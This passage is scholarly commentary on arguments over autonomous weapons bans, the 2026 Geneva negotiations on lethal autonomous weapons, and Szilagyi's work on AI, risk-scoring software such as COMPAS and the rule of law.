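Sharkey wants a worldwide ban on developing autonomous lethal targeting, mostly for reasons that Kerr and Szilagyi set aside. He argued in 2012 that robots could not distinguish civilians from fighters, judge proportionality or be held accountable for their mistakes. He also accused Arkin of giving humane names to ordinary software. Arkin's proposed robot had a "guilt" variable that rose with each perceived ethical violation, and the robot would stop firing once the variable passed a threshold. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name.

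Part of Sharkey's case is now out of date. He thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Only eight years later, Wood wrote that AI systems could recognise images better than humans. Sharkey also raised a problem that better cameras would not solve. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which is hard to translate into code.

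Sharkey comes closest to Kerr and Szilagyi when he warns that "military necessity will dictate that they are used, ready or not". He imagines a state that is losing a war and copies its enemy's robots before anyone has shown that they can discriminate. He cites as a precedent the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. In Sharkey's scenario, necessity leads armies to use weapons that are not ready. Kerr and Szilagyi fear that even weapons fit for use will change what armies regard as necessary, which could happen in the same war.

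Sharkey takes the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as his model for a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign them, yet he saw little substantial use of either weapon afterwards. Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions in their war, which weakens the precedent.

### Evidence from recent wars

Recent wars offer some evidence about Kerr and Szilagyi's prediction, but many of the systems involved are not clearly autonomous weapons. Heller wrote in 2023 that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. One of his examples, Russia's Lancet drone, circles an area and attacks a preselected target, so it does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target. Heller also notes it was unclear whether Lancets, or Ukraine's Punisher drones, had ever operated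 fully autonomously, because a human normally supervised them.

Software that recommends targets is a separate matter, since a person still authorises each attack. Schwarz and Renic discuss systems such as the American Project Maven, which search large amounts of data and nominate targets. They quote a rate of "as many as 80 targets in an hour" for the person approving them, or 45 seconds per target. At that speed, human approval may be close to a formality. They think the systems clearly prioritise speed and volume.

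That rate supports the premise that automation removes practical limits, in this case the time analysts need to find targets. It does not show how many of the approved targets an army then attacked, or how many civilian deaths its commanders accepted. The total number of strikes in Gaza or Ukraine would not be conclusive either, because it also depends on the intensity of the fighting, the supply of munitions and political orders.

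Some armed forces have records that would make a better test. Schmitt describes a procedure for estimating civilian harm in which strikes with higher expected harm need approval from a more senior commander. If an army adopted targeting software and then let junior officers approve strikes with more expected deaths, while little else about the war changed, that would be strong evidence that the software had raised the harm commanders accept. If the limits stayed the same and only the number of strikes rose, the army would be using more force under the same standard.

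### The Geneva negotiations

In 2013 Schmitt thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons were better understood. By November 2026, nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a plan by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for states to negotiate a treaty and complete a draft by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. The decision fell to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that Løvold took as evidence of broad support for international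 controls.

After negotiating into the early hours of 21 November, states at the conference agreed to begin drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The United States was among those that opposed such a mandate. The agreement does not commit states to making the new rules legally binding.

Ziegler reports that the Swiss foreign ministry saw the mandate as a significant step forward, while campaigners complained that it was the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

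For Kerr and Szilagyi's argument, what the rules require matters as much as whether they are legally binding. A binding treaty that only required autonomous weapons to comply with IHL would put Schmitt's position into law. If the treaty also required a person to examine and approve each attack, and that person had more than 45 seconds to do so, it would restore one of the practical limits that automation removes.

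## What did Szilagyi carry from her work with Kerr into her later work?

Kerr died in August 2019, while supervising Szilagyi's doctorate at the University of Ottawa. His colleague Michael Geist, in the tribute *In Memoriam*, names her among the people Kerr wrote with in his last decade. She finished with Peter Oliver and Jane Bailey as supervisors and defended the thesis on 7 October 2022. In its announcement, the University of Ottawa (2022) still described the thesis as written under Kerr's supervision.

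In the acknowledgements to her dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence & the Machine-ation of the Rule of Law* (2022), Szilagyi says the work would not exist without Kerr's guidance. She hoped to continue some of the stories "he had only just started telling". She traces many of its ideas to a reading group during her first law degree, to the We Robot conference and to her master's studies in Tel Aviv. The word "Machine-ation" in the title also follows the example of Kerr, who liked to invent at least one word per paper.

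Szilagyi draws most directly on Kerr's idea about prediction. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as predicting what courts will do, which helps people who might end up in front of one. Kerr feared that software would instead let the state predict what people will do and act to prevent it, rather than penalize them afterward. If an airline turns a woman away because a program rates her as dangerous, she has done nothing that a court could examine. Kerr worried about due process, the right to fair procedure. Szilagyi extends his worry to the rule of law, the ideal that power is exercised under known, contestable legal rules and not arbitrarily.

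### Self-driving laws

In her dissertation, Szilagyi argues against scholars she calls legal futurists. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who co-founded a legal software company, predicts a "legal singularity". He thinks that once the data on law are complete, software will be able to work out the legal consequences of any agreed set of facts. People might still dispute the facts, but rarely their legal consequences. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett propose "microdirectives", instructions fitted to each person's circumstances. For example, a driver might receive a speed limit calculated for her, her car and that evening's rain instead of a general one. Szilagyi calls the automated parts of a legal system "self-driving laws".

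She objects that the futurists assume machines will outperform people without asking what the performance consists of. Szilagyi thinks judges do more than find answers already contained in past decisions, so a faster searcher would not necessarily be a better judge. She borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judging to writing a chain novel, in which each writer adds a chapter that has to fit the earlier ones. But she rejects his view that an ideal judge would find a single right answer even in a hard case, one that no settled rule decides. From another legal scholar, Robert Cover, she takes the idea that law exists in the tension between what it is and what it ought to be. People give law its meaning by arguing over that gap, and she fears that automation would reduce the argument to administration.

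She illustrates the problem with a parable adapted from Bertrand Russell. A turkey that is fed at nine every morning concludes on Christmas Eve that it always will be, just before it is slaughtered. Courts, too, can follow a precedent for years and then abandon it. Software trained on the earlier decisions would predict that the precedent will stand. If the software only advises lawyers, it will be wrong once, but if it decides the cases, the precedent may never fall, because no judge is left to overturn it.

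Szilagyi also made a weaker argument, that algorithms could not yet take over judging. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that this argument is no longer very persuasive. Her main question is still relevant, because she asks what would happen to law if the futurists succeeded.

### A sentence with a risk score

Sentencing is a difficult test for Szilagyi because human judges do it inconsistently, and she reports the evidence of this. In a 1977 survey, 47 judges read the same five cases. For one burglary, their sentences ranged from five years in prison to thirty days and a $100 fine. A study of Israeli parole boards found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to almost zero during each session, then recovered after a food break. Later simulations suggested that the study had overestimated the effect.

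Formulas are more consistent than experts, but are sometimes only slightly more accurate. In one comparison she cites, mechanical formulas were right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent. That comparison did not involve sentencing decisions.

Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It uses a 137-item questionnaire, and the company does not reveal how it calculates the score. Szilagyi examines the program by asking which process, which values and whose story dominate. Suppose a nineteen-year-old with two previous arrests has pleaded guilty to burglary, and his employer will keep his job open if he stays out of prison. The judge receives his risk score before choosing a sentence.

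- **Process.** No rule fixes how much the job offer should count, so the judge has to reason about it. The program produces a score by the same method whether the case is easy or hard.
- **Values.** A sentence may be meant to punish, to protect the public or to help the offender reform, and these aims can conflict. The score concerns only the risk of another crime. A judge who relies on it heavily puts that risk first, even if no legislature told her to.
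- **Story.** The two arrests may partly reflect heavy policing where the young man lives. Szilagyi warns that police software can mistake more enforcement for more crime, and the same mistake could affect his score. He can explain the arrests to the judge, but he cannot find out how many points they cost him.

The judge may still ignore the score. Szilagyi doubts that this freedom matters much, because of automation bias, which also affected operators of missile defences. She observes that tools introduced only to assist people tend to gain authority over them.

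A defender of the software could reply that judges are opaque too. Szilagyi recalls a panel in New York at which a criminal law professor asked why a three-pound computer on a desk should trouble anyone more than the two-pound one inside a skull. Nobody in the room had a good answer. The best answer her own premises support is that a judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Those reasons may not be what really moved the judge, but they give the defendant something to contest.

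This answer also suggests a remedy that would leave the software in place. If the company published its formula and defendants could challenge each entry, much of the objection about secrecy would disappear, though the objection about values would remain. Szilagyi's own remedy is to give more weight to people's accounts of their lives, particularly those of groups the law has tended to ignore. She says she is offering ways of thinking about solutions rather than specific solutions, so a court deciding whether to buy such a program would get little practical guidance from her.

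### What came from the weapons work

Szilagyi cites "Asleep at the Switch?" in the dissertation, sometimes only for a definition, such as that of a human in the loop. Her most important borrowing concerns "technological somnambulism", the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for how societies sleepwalk into new conditions of life. She draws on the chapter for the claim that using a technology changes how people see the world, until they struggle to imagine alternatives. This idea is closely related to normative pull.

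Her legal example is much like the one about night fighting. Lawyers in a lawsuit must still hand over all relevant documents, but search tools have changed what counts as fulfilling that duty. Lawyers now search huge collections by keyword and spot-check the results. The profession accepts this as adequate, although a damning letter that contains none of the keywords may never be found.

She also continues the attack on technological neutrality. In 2012 Canada's Supreme Court treated downloading a video game like buying a copy in a shop, calling the internet merely "a technological taxi". Szilagyi answers this view with cases in which design was not neutral in its effects. One was Twitter's photo-cropping software, which favoured the lighter parts of an image and so kept cutting out darker-skinned people who stood beside lighter-skinned ones. Some users defended the software as mathematics,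 but she replies that they overlooked the unequal society in which it operated.

Szilagyi's later work also repeats a pattern of argument from her work with Kerr. They had argued that even if a robot obeyed humanitarian law perfectly, the danger would remain. In her dissertation, Szilagyi describes receiving a sarcastic email that began "Amazing", to which Gmail suggested three cheerful replies. A better program would have recognised the sarcasm, but she thinks this might be worse, because she would then be more willing to let the company's words stand in for her own. In both cases, people rely more on the machine as it improves, though she does not present the anecdote as a continuation of the weapons argument.

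The subjects are nevertheless very different. On the battlefield, people apply the law and the machine changes what they are able to do, whereas in a self-driving legal system the machine applies the law. The fear about the battlefield is that humanitarian law would permit more force, and the fear about the legal system is that domestic law would become harder to contest. In one respect, Szilagyi trusts the laws of war more in her dissertation than she did in her work with Kerr. She writes in the dissertation that legal and moral limits keep technology from exerting inappropriate authority on the battlefield, and that they are part of the reason a human is kept in the loop, whereas she and Kerr had argued that such limits would loosen.

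### From the dissertation to the book

In October 2024, Szilagyi addressed American policymakers in *Maintaining the Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, an article for the online forum Just Security. The US Department of Justice had begun a "Justice AI Initiative" to report to the president on AI in the justice system. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had stressed when announcing it that existing laws still applied and that discrimination using AI is still discrimination.

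Szilagyi partly agrees. She writes that the best laws on new technology are usually at least somewhat neutral, because legislators don't have to rewrite them for every product. This is milder than the joint chapter's warning that neutrality is not a safe presumption. But she thinks AI may need its own rules in the justice system, because it adapts, works very fast and can reach results that even its programmers cannot explain.

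The article gives private companies more prominence than the weapons work did. People usually apply the rule of law to the state, but a state that buys COMPAS lets a company's trade secret affect how long someone spends in prison. Szilagyi wants legislatures to oversee such purchases.

She also extends the idea of automation bias to ChatGPT. She has seen it produce lists of real cases with a few invented ones among them, all correctly formatted. A lawyer who checks the first six and finds they are real may not check the rest. Newer models may invent fewer cases, but a lawyer who finds a mistake only once in a hundred lists has even less reason to check the whole list.

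The University of Chicago Press published her book, *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence*, in September 2026. It keeps the dissertation's three parts and the order of its eight chapters. The clearest change is in the last chapter, which now covers large language models instead of natural language processing, the broader field of software that handles human language. In 2022 she had put the dissertation's questions to GPT-3, an early large language model, and criticised its answers. She was then anticipating software that might draft laws or judgments, and by 2024 she was writing about lawyers who had already cited ChatGPT's fabrications in court.

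According to the publisher's description, Szilagyi argues that language models and machine learning undermine the "visioning function" of legal stories, meaning their use in imagining a different society. In her view, software built on biased past data would make a more equal future harder to reach. This idea was already in the dissertation, but it is central in the description, along with the weakening of limits on private power.

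Szilagyi has also returned to We Robot, the conference where she and Kerr first presented their weapons paper. In 2025, she and Marina Pavlović of the University of Ottawa won its Ian R. Kerr Memorial Best Paper Award for "Consensus ad artificialis", a paper on contract theory and generative AI (University of Ottawa, 2025). The title alters *consensus ad idem*, the legal phrase for the meeting of minds that a contract requires. Szilagyi and Pavlović shared the award with Claire Huntington of Columbia University, who wrote about AI companions and the family.

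### The case that AI could help

Eleftheria Papadaki, a legal scholar trained at Harvard, thinks the debate has focused too much on what AI might damage. In *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?* (2025), she observes that most of it concerns due process. She prefers a fuller idea of the rule of law in a democracy that includes pluralism and equal citizenship, and argues that large language models could strengthen both. They could explain proposed policies to people with little time to study them, and help citizens deliberate and organise. They could also give a voice to recent immigrants and children, who cannot vote. Papadaki accepts that the models have shortcomings and wants them to complement democratic institutions.

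Szilagyi could probably accept much of this, though what follows is inferred from her earlier work, not taken from a published reply. She allows that supervised AI might solve some old legal problems, and she quotes the legal theorist Paul Gowder's suggestion that widely available legal technology could serve "the powerless". A tenant who uses a language model to understand an eviction notice and write an objection is better able to contest a decision, and Szilagyi wants the rule of law to protect that ability.

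She would probably ask who owns the model and whether the objection still matches what the tenant meant. If thousands of tenants accept the same suggested wording, more people will have taken part, but the housing authority may hear fewer different stories. She would disagree most strongly if the authority then used a model to decide the objections. Papadaki's case for helping citizens to speak does not by itself justify automating the work of the official who has to answer them.
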